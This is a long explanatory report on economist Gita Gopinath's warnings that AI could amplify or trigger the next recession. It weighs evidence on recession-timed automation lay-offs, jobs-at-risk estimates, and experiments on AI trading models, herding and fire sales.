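# Gita Gopinath's warning that AI could deepen the next economic downturn

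## What did Gopinath warn of, and how has her warning changed?

Gita Gopinath is a Harvard economist who was second-in-command of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) from January 2022 to August 2025. On 30 May 2024, at the AI for Good summit in Geneva, she argued that AI, once widely used, could make an ordinary recession much deeper and longer. She described this as a risk, not a prediction. She has since repeated this argument and added another, that investors may have overpaid for AI companies and that a fall in those companies' share prices could stop the American economy from growing.

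The IMF dates from 1945 and has 191 member countries. It exists to promote economic and financial stability, and it lends to countries that run critically short of money, according to the *Harvard Gazette* article *Gita Gopinath returns to economics faculty after historic IMF leadership*. The IMF therefore has a practical reason to look for crises early, and its staff constantly monitor the world economy. Gopinath joined in January 2019 as its first female chief economist and ran the World Economic Outlook, the Fund's regular forecast. As first deputy managing director, her title when she gave the speech, she oversaw this monitoring and worked on the Fund's programmes for Argentina and Ukraine, according to the IMF (2025).

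A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts more than a few months. Gopinath uses both that term and the looser word "downturn". Generative AI means systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. A trigger starts a downturn, and a crisis amplifier then makes it deeper or longer. In 2008, losses on American mortgages were a trigger, and forced asset sales by indebted banks were an amplifier.

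### The speech of May 2024

Gopinath assumed that another downturn will come sooner or later, which few economists would dispute. In the IMF's *Crisis Amplifier?* (2024), the prepared text of the speech, she discussed how a downturn would unfold in an economy where AI had become widespread. She offered no view of what would cause it.

Gopinath's warning began with jobs. When profits are high, firms can afford to automate tasks and still keep the workers who did them, even though those workers now add less value. When sales fall, firms lay these workers off to cut costs. Job losses that automation made possible over several years therefore happen together in a downturn. Gopinath cited an estimate that nearly 90 percent of automation-related job losses in the United States since the mid-1980s came in the first year of a recession. She expected AI to enlarge the effect because it can do skilled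 office work as well as clerical and factory work. She put the share of jobs at risk of replacement at 30 percent in advanced economies, 20 percent in emerging markets and 18 percent in low-income countries. Many of the people laid off would lack the skills for the remaining jobs and stay unemployed for a long time. They would also struggle to repay their debts, which would hurt banks.

Gopinath also warned about financial markets, where investment firms are replacing older trading programs with self-learning models. These models perform poorly when events differ from their training data. In an unfamiliar recession, she argued, many of them could sell at once to reduce risk, and the falling prices would seem to justify the sales and prompt more selling. She saw the same weakness in supply chains. Companies that use AI forecasts to set production and inventory could be relying on outdated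 information. Production would then swing between too much and too little, causing delays and shortages. If all this happened within a few years, governments with high debts and slow growth would have little money to support workers and firms.

Mass lay-offs require AI good enough to do people's work, while market panics and botched production plans require AI that fails when conditions change. Both can be true of the same system, which may handle routine tasks well and still misjudge an unfamiliar event. Gopinath said that AI which coped better with novel events would pose less danger to markets and supply chains. But the same improvement would make AI a fuller substitute for workers, so it could make the lay-offs larger.

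Her safeguards came in three groups:

- **Tax.** Governments should stop favouring automation over people. She ruled out a special tax on AI.
- **Workers.** Governments should spend more on education and training and make unemployment insurance more generous.
- **Finance and supply chains.** Supervisors should learn how AI works, financial firms should disclose how they use it, and companies should put their models through stress tests, which are trials of how a model would cope with a severe imagined event.

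More broadly, Gopinath called for a "serious international effort to AI-proof the economy". It would start with closely tracking how firms adopt AI and developing detailed scenarios for employment, productivity and financial stability. Without that work, she said, policymakers could be "flying blind" in the next recession.

Gopinath said that most warnings about AI at the time concerned security, privacy, misinformation and ethics, and that most international efforts to reduce the danger had the same focus. Fear for jobs was not new, and she had voiced it herself a year earlier. She now linked the danger to the business cycle, arguing that the same amount of AI would do more harm in a downturn than in good years. If she is right, governments cannot treat steady employment in good years as evidence that jobs will be safe in a downturn.

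The press mostly relayed Gopinath's argument, and neither Axios nor *Fortune* asked another economist about her reasoning. *How AI could roil the next economic crisis*, in Axios, said she was describing a risk, not making a prediction, and discussed her argument alongside a speech that the US Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, was about to give on AI in finance. *IMF official delivers stark warning on AI's potential* (Ma, 2024), in *Fortune*, quoted the words she spoke in Geneva, which differ in places from the prepared text. Her remark that "no two recessions tend to be the same" makes the case against the trading models more sharply than the prepared text did. *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, an AI Frontiers article on how governments might prepare for displaced workers, later gave her job-loss estimate as "up to 90%" and credited the speech for its chart.

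### How the recession came into it

On 5 June 2023, Gopinath gave a lecture at the University of Glasgow for the 300th anniversary of Adam Smith's birth. In *The Power and Perils of the "Artificial Hand"* (2023), she weighed large potential gains from AI against large potential disruption. She cited a study in which an AI assistant made customer-service agents 14 percent more productive, and a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise global output by 7 percent over a decade. She also cited estimates that two-thirds of American occupations were exposed to some form of automation, and the economist Daron Acemoglu's worry that AI might replace workers without creating better jobs for them.

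Gopinath's Glasgow speech already contained much of the later one. She asked for nimbler safety nets, training, and a check on whether tax systems encouraged firms to replace labour indiscriminately. But recessions played no part in her argument, and the disruption she described could have come at any point in the economic cycle.

Part of Gopinath's later argument appeared in a *Financial Times* interview from the same days. Economists had long assumed that workers who lost factory jobs to machines would find new ones in other industries. "It was a very bad assumption to make," she said, as Prakash (2023) reported in *The IMF's No. 2 official says experts were wrong*. If displaced workers do not move smoothly into new jobs, a burst of lay-offs leads to long unemployment, and the timing of the lay-offs matters.

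By November 2024, recession had become central to Gopinath's warning. In an interview at the Fortune Global Forum in New York, she said of automation's effect on jobs, "You see it when the recession strikes" (Confino, 2024, *Recession could create an 'abrupt shift' in AI adoption*). She tied this to jobless recoveries, in which output grows again after a recession but employment keeps falling or barely rises. She said these happen because companies finally let workers go, automate the task completely and do not hire again.

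In the words quoted in Confino's article, Gopinath said that AI's effect on jobs becomes visible in a recession. The article opens with a stronger claim, that AI will not replace workers on a large scale until a recession comes. Its headline also describes an abrupt shift in AI adoption, whereas in her account firms adopt AI during the good years and the abrupt change is in employment. She was not pessimistic about AI itself. The IMF estimated that AI would add between 0.1 and 0.8 percentage points to growth, and she called the upper figure "a pretty strong effect" for a world economy growing at about 3 percent.

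She also told policymakers that the absence of visible job losses did not rule out a sudden shift later. That follows from her mechanism, but it makes the warning hard to test, because stable employment figures are not evidence for or against it while the economy is growing.

### From amplifier to possible trigger

Gopinath left the IMF at the end of August 2025 and rejoined Harvard on 1 September, a date she gave in a post quoted by The American Bazaar. Six weeks later, her focus had shifted from companies that use AI to people who own AI shares. In *Gita Gopinath on the crash that could torch $35trn of wealth* (Gopinath, 2025), an essay for *The Economist*, she compared the enthusiasm for AI with the late 1990s, when investors bid up internet companies until the dotcom crash of 2000.

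Gopinath calculates that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dotcom crash would cost American households over $20 trillion, about 70 percent of US gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year). Households would spend less as a result, cutting consumption growth by 3.5 percentage points. Because consumption makes up most but not all of the economy, GDP growth would drop by about two points, before any fall in business investment. That would bring an economy that grows at 2 to 3 percent a year close to a standstill. Foreign investors would lose more than $15 trillion, about 20 percent of the rest of the world's GDP.

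Gopinath's $20 trillion figure for household losses depends on how large a fall counts as dotcom-sized. *What If?*, a post on the economics blog Econbrowser, applied a 26 percent drop to about $51 trillion of household wealth in shares and mutual funds. The resulting loss is roughly $13 trillion, at most two-thirds of Gopinath's figure. A $20 trillion loss on the same holdings would require prices to fall by nearly 40 percent. Either loss would be enormous, and a change in sentiment about AI could plausibly trigger it because so much of the American market's value is in a few companies. *When it all comes crashing down* (2025), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, noted that the 20 largest companies in the S&P 500 share index made up 52 percent of its value, and that businesses connected with AI dominated the top ten.

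Gopinath repeated her 2024 argument at a Harvard panel in March 2026. The moderator asked her whether there was an AI bubble and how AI could turn a downturn into a crisis. In her answer, which DeSmith (2026) published in full in *From the Studio*, she did not discuss the bubble and returned to the question of what happens in a "plain-vanilla recession" after several years of automation "building under the surface". She now put the share of job losses in a recession's first year at around 85 percent. If a recession came before new kinds of work had appeared, she said, job losses could be much bigger than those after the 2008 financial crisis.

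Her colleague Carmen Reinhart, a historian of financial crises, saw symptoms of a bubble in high share prices relative to earnings and in the growing use of debt to pay for AI. Dani Rodrik, the third economist on the panel, thought American growth depended on fragile optimism about AI. He saw a 20 percent chance that the war with Iran would end that optimism and lead to something much worse.

Gopinath was then far from calling AI a trigger. Asked whether there would be a recession without the investment in AI, she said "No", an answer the *Harvard Gazette* also reported in *Economists weigh consequences of war, tariffs, AI* (2026). A month later she told GZERO Media (2026) that the lift from AI and the drag from tariffs had been "almost equivalent". Together, these statements suggest that AI investment was supporting growth, but that its absence alone would not have caused a recession. By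 September the head of the IMF was concerned that AI spending was hiding the damage from the conflict in the Middle East, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *IMF chief warns AI boom is masking economic fragility from oil shocks*.

In November 2026 Gopinath went further, on a podcast with the Indian host Raj Shamani. "I personally think that there will be a correction," she said, meaning a fall in the value investors place on AI companies, and added that nobody could tell when. The news agency IANS reported her reasons in *Gita Gopinath warns of correction in AI boom* (2026). Companies were putting close to $1 trillion into AI in 2026 alone, and with so many competitors she could not see how each would earn enough to recover its money. They also depend on one another. The chip maker Nvidia invests in AI laboratories, which use the money to buy Nvidia's chips, so the collapse of a laboratory would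 hurt Nvidia too. In Glasgow she had mentioned the dominance of a single chip company as a problem of market power, but now she was warning that one company's failure could spread to others. IANS also reported her as saying that a large correction could take US growth to zero or below, because American spending relies on the wealth AI shares have created.

The podcast warning is about a trigger. It concerns AI as something investors own, whereas the 2024 speech concerned the use of AI in firms, trading desks and warehouses. The danger she described in the podcast would exist even if no employer had replaced a worker with AI. She was also more willing to make a prediction in 2026. In 2024 she predicted only that another downturn would come, but in the podcast she predicted a correction, without giving a date, and said only that it might hurt growth. Her March answer is consistent with the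 later warning, because an economy can do without the extra growth that AI investment brings and still suffer badly when households lose trillions of dollars in a crash.

The two arguments can also work in sequence, with a crash bringing on a recession and the recession prompting firms to dismiss people whose tasks they have already automated. Gopinath expects a correction because of competition among AI companies, not because their products fail. A price war that ruined some of them could leave employers with cheap and capable tools just when they most wanted to cut costs. Fewer jobs would be in danger if a crash instead showed AI to be less useful than investors had hoped.

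## Do machines replace workers mainly in recessions?

Gopinath's warning about employment depends on a delay between automating a task and dismissing the person who used to do it. High profits are one reason for the delay. Dismissal also has drawbacks, such as severance pay and lost know-how, and managers who are struggling to meet demand have little time to reorganise an office. When sales fall, they have both the time to reorganise and a motive to cut jobs.

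Economists have suspected since Joseph Schumpeter wrote about "creative destruction" in 1939 that firms adjust to new technology in bursts (Hershbein and Kahn, 2016, *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*). One explanation, the main argument of Gopinath's speech, is that firms automate in good years and dismiss people in bad ones. Another is that firms put off automating until a downturn, when they lose few sales by stopping to reorganise. Gopinath used this explanation too when she said that many firms automated after the 2008 crisis instead of rehiring.

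If firms in a recession dismiss only people whose work they have already automated with AI, the lay-offs can be no larger than the automation of the preceding years. But if the recession also makes firms automate faster, even an economy that had adopted little AI beforehand could lose many jobs.

### American recessions since 1970

Gopinath's figure of nearly 90 percent comes from the economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu. Their paper *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2012, revised 2018) uses data from July 1967 to December 2017 from the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate. They separated routine occupations, which consist mostly of tasks that follow well-defined steps, from the rest. The routine group includes bank tellers, mail clerks, retail salespeople and machine operators, and the other group includes managers, programmers, janitors and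 home care aides. To allow for population growth, they divided employment in each group by the number of people aged 16 or over.

Routine employment per head was fairly steady until the late 1980s and then fell by 29 log points, or about 25 percent, between 1990 and 2017. A log point is one hundredth of a unit on the natural logarithm scale. For small changes it is almost the same as 1 percent, but the two diverge as changes grow.

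Eighty-eight percent of the decline in routine employment per head came during or close to a recession. Routine employment per head fell by 3.5 percent up to the end of the 1991 recession and by another 1.8 percent in the recovery. It fell by 6.2 percent in the two years around the end of the 2001 recession, and by 11.3 percent in the two years around the end of the 2009 recession. Between these drops it was roughly flat.

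Jaimovich and Siu linked this staircase to jobless recoveries. The table combines their results with the dates of American recessions set by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private body. The trough is the month the economy stops shrinking.

| Recession ending in | Length of recession (months) | Months after the trough until employment per head turned up |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 11 | 6 |
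| 1975 | 16 | 4 |
| 1982 | 16 | 2 |
| 1991 | 8 | 17 |
| 2001 | 8 | 23 |
| 2009 | 18 | 23 |

The average wait for employment to turn up after a recession's trough rose from 4 months in the three earlier recessions to 21 in the later ones. Jaimovich and Siu calculated that if routine employment had recovered after the later recessions as it did after the earlier ones, total employment would have turned up within five to seven months. Longer recessions cannot explain the increase, since those of 1991 and 2001 were shorter than any of the earlier three. Slower growth in output cannot explain it either, because output turned up at the trough every time.

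Routine workers also suffered most of the job losses in the earlier recessions. They accounted for 97 percent of the fall in employment per head in 1970 and 1975. In 1982, routine employment per head fell by more than total employment per head, because other employment grew. But the jobs came back after those recessions. The American record is therefore stronger evidence that employers stopped rehiring than that they began using recessions to lay off people whom machines had replaced.

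### What the 88 percent measures

Gopinath described the losses as "automation related" and placed them in "the first year of recessions", but neither description fits the study. Jaimovich and Siu counted losses from six months before each recession began to six months after it ended. The three recessions lasted 8, 8 and 18 months, so the study's windows lasted 20, 20 and 30 months, for a total of 70. The first years of those recessions total 36 months, about half as long.

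The mistake is easy to make because NBER's *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2013), a summary of an earlier version of the paper, put the share at 92 percent and described the losses as falling "within 12 months" of recessions. Seventy months is only about a fifth of the period from 1990 to 2017, so the losses were still concentrated around recessions. But Gopinath's wording, taken literally, implies that nearly all the losses came within a year, when some came before the recession began and some after it ended.

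A larger problem is that Jaimovich and Siu counted every routine job lost, whether or not automation was the cause. Employers also moved routine work abroad, and 37 percent of the decline was in manufacturing, which faced foreign competition as well. The study's measure, employment per adult, falls when more people retire, too. Automation was probably a major cause, since routine jobs disappeared across many industries, but Jaimovich and Siu did not estimate its share.

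The staircase pattern in routine employment does not prove that firms delay lay-offs either. Suppose automation removes 1 percent of routine jobs every year, while the business cycle adds 1 percent in each of five good years and removes 5 percent in one bad year. Routine employment would stay flat for five years and then drop by 6 percent. The whole loss would appear in the recession, even though automation had continued at the same pace throughout and no firm had waited for a downturn.

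If firms postpone lay-offs until a recession, steady employment during growth gives no reassurance about the next downturn. If automation instead replaces workers at a similar rate in good years and bad, any acceleration would reduce employment in the affected occupations during growth, which would give governments some notice.

Gaggl and Kaufmann (2015), in *The Cyclical Component of Labor Market Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, grouped American occupations purely by how employment rose and fell, and arrived at almost the same division between routine and other jobs as one based on the work itself. Around 1990, typical employment growth in the routine group during expansions fell from 0.19 percent a quarter to slightly below zero, while its typical loss in recessions rose from 0.7 to 1.3 percent a quarter. Automation at an even pace would have reduced employment growth by the same amount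 in expansions and recessions. The recession figure worsened by about three times as much, which favours Gopinath's view, although the severity of the 2009 recession may explain part of the gap. However, expansions last much longer than recessions, so the growth lost in expansions also adds up to many jobs.

Some researchers dispute that the decline of routine work caused the jobless recoveries. Gaggl and Kaufmann report that a paper by Christopher Foote and Richard Ryan attributed these recoveries to large shocks to the whole economy and gave the loss of middle-skill jobs only a minor role.

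The most recent recession, from February to April 2020, falls outside Jaimovich and Siu's data and does not settle the dispute. American employers began adding jobs again in May, so a jobless recovery is not inevitable even when powerful office software is widely available. But lockdowns caused that recession, and many people who lost their jobs expected to be recalled, so a recession caused by an ordinary fall in demand would be a better test.

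### Outside the United States

In the speech, Gopinath said that the loss of routine jobs had caused jobless recoveries in both the United States and Western Europe. The claim is weak for Western Europe. In *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?*, Graetz and Michaels (2017) examined 71 recessions in 17 developed countries between 1970 and 2011. They reasoned that if technology had caused America's jobless recoveries, other rich countries should have had them too, because routine work was also declining there.

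They found no such pattern across the 17 countries. Output recovered more slowly after 1985 than before, but employment did not recover significantly more slowly. Industries with more routine work or more exposure to industrial robots did no worse than others in the later recoveries. The United States was the exception. In the first year after a recession, a US industry whose work was one standard deviation more routine lost about 2 percentage points more growth in hours worked than it would have before 1986. Across all 17 countries, the figure was 0.2 to 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

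Jaimovich and Siu tested 14 European countries and reached a different answer. Before 1990, employment typically rose by more in the year after a recession than it had fallen during the recession. After 1990, it typically kept falling. They divided each recovery by the size of the preceding loss, whereas Graetz and Michaels compared growth rates and could also compare industries within a country. The industry comparison is more direct evidence about technology, because a general change in European labour markets could have slowed recoveries even if machines had no effect. Jaimovich and Siu concluded that the international link needed further study.

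If the pattern is mainly American, something besides technology must help cause it. Graetz and Michaels mention weaker trade unions, which may make it easier to replace workers in a slump, and extended unemployment benefits, which may slow the return to work. The evidence for Gopinath's warning about jobs is therefore strongest for the United States. The same AI could have a different effect in countries with different employment laws.

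### What firms did after 2008

Employment totals cannot show what happens inside firms. Hershbein and Kahn got a closer look by analysing nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010 to 2015. They compared American cities that the 2008 recession hit hard with cities that suffered less.

Job advertisements in the hard-hit cities became about 5 percentage points more likely to list education and experience requirements, relative to those elsewhere, and 2 to 3 points more likely to list cognitive or computer skills. Most of the difference remained in 2015, when local job markets had largely recovered, so employers were not just taking advantage of a temporary surplus of applicants. Firms in these cities also bought more computers, and those that invested most tended to raise their requirements most. This is good evidence that a recession can speed up the adoption of technology.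 It better fits the idea that firms automate during a slump than the idea that they had already automated and were waiting to dismiss people.

Lay-offs in routine manual jobs rose sharply in the hard-hit cities, and employment in those jobs stayed low. In routine office jobs, lay-offs rose only modestly and employment did not fall relative to other cities. Employers expected more of these office workers, and wages rose slightly. Since generative AI mainly affects office work, the office jobs are the more relevant precedent, and they suggest that a recession may change many jobs without eliminating them.

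This evidence is only partly reassuring, because a comparison between cities cannot detect a loss that hit all of them equally. Jaimovich and Siu found that routine office employment fell across the country in recessions. Employers that raise their requirements can also shut out the people who used to do the work, even where the number of jobs doesn't fall. The Upjohn Institute's *Do recessions accelerate the adoption of technology and offshoring?* points out that when such changes happen together, many workers need retraining at the same time.

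### Where the figures for jobs at risk come from

Gopinath's figures for jobs at risk (30, 20 and 18 percent) closely match those in *Gen-AI*, an IMF staff study by Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues (January 2024). The study gives 33 percent for advanced economies, 24 for emerging markets and 18 for low-income countries, so she seems to have rounded the first two down. It presents its authors' views, not the IMF's official position.

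These percentages are the share of people who work in occupations with high exposure and low complementarity. Exposure means the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities that an occupation requires. Complementarity concerns whether AI is more likely to help the worker or replace them. To estimate it, the researchers used six features of each occupation, which Melina (2024) lists:

- how much it involves speaking to people
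- responsibility for results and for others' health
- physical conditions, such as working outdoors
- how serious mistakes are and how freely the worker makes decisions
- how routine the work is
- the training it requires

Judges and clerks are both highly exposed to AI because it can handle much of the text they deal with. Society is unlikely to let software pass sentence unsupervised, so AI would probably help judges. Clerks have less protection of this kind. Telemarketers also have high exposure and low complementarity.

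The median occupation on each scale separates high from low. An occupation is therefore highly exposed only relative to others, and the method does not measure how much of its work AI can do. If AI became twice as capable but the ranking of occupations stayed the same, the percentages would not change. The percentages are also not a forecast of job losses because Cazzaniga and colleagues held the tasks in each occupation and the size of each industry fixed. They left out how fast firms adopt AI, what it costs and whether higher productivity creates new demand for workers, and their method does not take recessions into account.

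The study could also understate the danger. Its authors warn that people in high-complementarity jobs may lose work if they lack the skills to use AI, and that society may come to accept unsupervised AI in more roles. The study supports Gopinath's claim that the next wave of automation could reach higher up the pay scale. In the six countries with detailed data, the share of workers with high exposure and low complementarity was similar for low and high earners, whereas earlier automation mostly threatened middle earners.

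### Job losses without a recession

No recession has yet tested Gopinath's claim about AI. The American economy was still growing in late 2026, so the evidence so far comes from good years, when, by her argument, firms would mostly keep their staff.

Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied records from ADP, a large American payroll company, in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022, relative to people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Critics pointed out that interest rates had risen and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, either of which could have reduced junior hiring without AI. In October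 2025, researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no discernible disruption in the labour market as a whole. The findings are compatible, because young people in exposed occupations are a small part of the workforce.

Revelio Labs, a company that analyses workforce data, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak, which followed more than a decade of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which suggests a link but does not prove one. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call centres found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

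The latest national figures are harder to interpret. *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (PBS News, 2026) reports that American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0 percent because people left the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). One economist he quoted called the figures "awesomely strong" and argued that firms could not find enough people to hire. Low unemployment can also hide discouraged workers who have stopped looking, a group Gopinath mentioned in her account of the years after 2008. The headline figures cannot distinguish between these explanations or isolate the effect of AI.

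Some job losses during growth are consistent with Gopinath's timing. A firm that keeps its experienced staff but stops recruiting juniors is behaving much as she described, since it avoids dismissals while it can afford to. Research cited by Cazzaniga and colleagues shows that routine jobs declined in a similar way, mostly because fewer people entered them from unemployment or from outside the labour force. Call centres, where staff turnover is high, can also shrink without mass lay-offs by not replacing those who leave. Her mechanism suits occupations in which people stay for years and employers have to choose between keeping and dismissing them.

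If firms with rising sales dismissed experienced staff on a large scale, that would be much stronger evidence against Gopinath's view, because she expects employers to keep these workers until a downturn. It would also leave fewer jobs to be lost in the next recession. AI could then do as much harm to employment as she fears, but the harm would be spread over more years, and AI would amplify a crisis less.

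## Could AI make markets and supply chains fall faster?

The loan losses that Gopinath expected to follow mass lay-offs would occur even if no bank or fund used AI. Their size would depend on how many people lost their jobs and how long they stayed out of work.

AI investment models could make markets fall faster in a recession unlike those in their training data. In the text that the IMF published, Gopinath gave "unfamiliar patterns of job losses" as an example. Data from earlier recessions may include many defaults by factory workers but few by well-paid office workers. If many models moved money into safe assets, such as government bonds, at about the same time, other assets would fall in price, which would make the move look correct. The result could be a fire sale, in which forced or hurried selling pushes prices down and causes more selling. Even experts often cannot explain what these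 models do, so supervisors would struggle to judge whether and how to intervene.

Fire sales are much older than modern AI. According to *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026), formulas that sold shares whenever prices fell governed between $60 billion and $90 billion of American investments in October 1987 and contributed to that month's crash. AI would count as a crisis amplifier only if it made such episodes larger, faster or more frequent.

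### A run on a fund

A run on an investment fund shows how some investors' sales can make selling the best choice for everyone else. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, took a standard model of such a run and put AI systems in the place of the investors. Each investor holds one share and either redeems it for cash now or stays until the fund's investments mature. The fund has to sell assets at a discount to pay those who leave, and those who stay bear the cost. If W of the N investors redeem, each of the others receives:

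[N − W(1+λ)] / (N − W) × R1 × Rθ

R1 is the amount an investor gets for redeeming. λ measures how hard the assets are to sell. When λ is 0.25, the fund must sell assets worth $1.25 to raise $1. Rθ is the return on whatever the fund still holds, and it rises with θ, the strength of the economy. The table shows a fund with ten investors, λ of 0.25, R1 of 1 and Rθ of 1.2.

| Investors who redeem | Payoff from staying | Payoff from redeeming |
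|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The fund's investments are equally good in every row, but an investor should stay if they expect fewer than four others to leave and get out if they expect more than four, so fear of a run can cause one. A recession makes this easier because if Rθ fell to 1.05, two redemptions would make staying the worse choice.

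Anand and colleagues ran the game with 30 active investors in a fund of 50. One set of investors used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that trading firms already use. A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge of the payoffs and keeps an estimate of what each choice is worth. In this experiment, it moved that estimate a tenth of the way towards each new result, over 500,000 rounds. When returns were certain, these investors did well. They all redeemed in a weak economy, all stayed in a strong one, and all switched at the same point in between.

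The researchers then added default risk. The fund now paid 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, which left the average return unchanged. An investor who cares only about the average return should behave as before, but the Q-learning investors redeemed far too much, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. If θ is 0.8, for example, staying is worth 1.6 on average when nobody leaves. Five defaults in a row would cut an estimate of 1.6 to about 0.94, less than the 1 that redeeming always pays. The algorithm would then redeem, and because it experiments less as training goes on, it would seldom try staying again and correct the estimate. The bias shrank when investors recovered part of their money in a default, but slower learning only delayed it.

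This looks much like the excessive caution that Gopinath feared, but the cause is different. She was concerned about events that a model had never encountered, whereas the Q-learning investors had encountered defaults thousands of times and learned the wrong lesson from them.

The other investors were copies of a language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528. Default risk barely affected them, because they calculated the average return and acted on it. But they were harder to predict when either a full run or no run could be self-fulfilling. Copies with identical instructions formed different expectations of one another, so some redeemed and some stayed. Once each received a slightly different private estimate of the economy's strength, they followed the same strategy and redeemed about as often as the theory predicts. They were steadier than the Q-learning algorithms, but even then they made some panic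 withdrawals from a sound fund, and more when its assets were harder to sell.

### Selling together without copying

Herding is when investors copy one another's trades and set aside their own information. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee (2025) report that language models herded less than people. They used language models to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Participants take turns trading an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the current price, the earlier trades and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time.

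The models traded on their own signals in 61 to 97 percent of decisions, depending on the version of the game, compared with 46 to 51 percent for the professionals. When the models ignored their signals, they mostly traded against the crowd. In nearly two-thirds of their written explanations, they worked out the asset's value from the signal alone, without using the information in other people's trades.

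In one version of the game, following the crowd was the more profitable choice in over a third of decisions, but the models never did it. The models herded in 47 percent of decisions after Hansen and Lee told them when herding would be profitable. A trading firm would tune its models for profit, so models in commercial use might herd much more than the main result suggests.

Hansen and Lee also used models that are far behind the best of late 2026, namely Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Newer models may handle unfamiliar conditions better. When the researchers reversed the usual colours, so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got every decision wrong, while the more advanced Claude 3.7 Sonnet traded much as before. But newer models do not always trade more sensibly than people. *Dissecting AI Trading*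 (2026) put fourteen frontier models in a simulated market and found familiar human biases, including a strong tendency to expect recent price movements to continue, which gives an investor a reason to sell when prices fall.

AI models can also sell together without copying each other. In the laboratory, each trader had a private signal, so traders who relied on their own information often disagreed. In a real market, many models read the same news and prices, so two similar models that ignore each other can still reach the same conclusion and sell in the same minute. Hansen and Lee did not study this possibility or include a crisis in their experiment. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents rely more on the crowd when markets are under stress.

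Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured how alike language models are as traders. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each decision that followed from the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The remaining quirks were more alike among more capable models, whether or not the same company had made them. Shared quirks, unlike those that differ between traders, do not cancel out in a large market. The researchers estimate that about half of the variation in a single model's quirks would remain however many models took part.

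Ross and colleagues then simulated a market. When the models received accurate information, adding more of them kept the price closer to the asset's true value. The effect reversed when every model read the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In a market with only AI traders, pricing errors grew to five to seven times the baseline. The test was harsh, since the comments told the models to trade on the lower figure and the only other traders bought and sold at random. Even so, it supports a central part of Gopinath's argument. Similar models steady a market while their shared information is accurate, but that information could easily be wrong in an unfamiliar recession.

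Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated AI agents that manage savings for the public and found that the worst market-wide selling came instead from automatic safety rules. These rules cut a client's investments when prices swing widely or losses pass a set limit, and the agents checked them every day for every client. Five-day losses in the worst cases were 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as under an older kind of automated adviser that worked from the same opinions but reviewed each client once a month. Dividing clients among more AI providers made almost no difference. Together, varying the rules, spreading trades over several days and adding a brake on AI trading reduced the worst selling by 63 percent.

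Kohli's result differs from that of Ross and colleagues partly because of how Kohli built the simulation. The agents' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another, while Gopinath feared that models would all abandon risky assets altogether. But Kohli's result suggests that a fire sale could begin among AI agents with quite different opinions if they all followed similar rules for limiting losses.

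### From weeks to minutes

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) use game theory to argue that AI would make crises faster and more severe. In their account, AI adds to weaknesses the financial system already has: heavy borrowing, shortages of cash and poor knowledge of who owes what to whom. AI systems process information quickly, learn from much the same data and have a strong incentive to act before their rivals.

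In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence*, Danielsson (2026) explains how each institution chooses between staying in the market and selling when a shock arrives. A bank may pursue profit on 999 days out of 1,000 but care only about survival on the remaining day. If the shock looks manageable, staying is profitable, and an AI that buys while others sell will steady prices. If the shock threatens the bank's survival, the best course is to sell before anyone else does. When the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold first and lost little. Credit Suisse and Nomura, the slowest to sell, lost $5.5 billion and $2.87 billion respectively.

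People take time to recognise such a moment and agree on what to do. Danielsson expects AI to shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours. Central banks still respond at human speed, he adds, so an AI that predicts help will come too late has more reason to pull out. A slow official response would then make a crisis both more likely and harder to contain. AI would also absorb many small shocks, so markets could be calmer on most days but fall harder on the worst ones. Supervisors who judged the danger by ordinary days would underestimate it, much as steady employment during growth could lead them to underestimate the risk to jobs.

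The weak point in this argument is that AI could in theory either run or stay, and nobody has seen which it would do in a real crisis. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, fairly calls sudden crashes among similar agents "mechanistically plausible". A fast crash also need not cause the long, deep downturn Gopinath warned of. In a flash crash, prices collapse and recover within minutes, usually with little effect on the wider economy. A fast crash would contribute to a deep downturn if it ruined banks or funds, or stopped them lending, before prices could recover.

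### How much money AI controls

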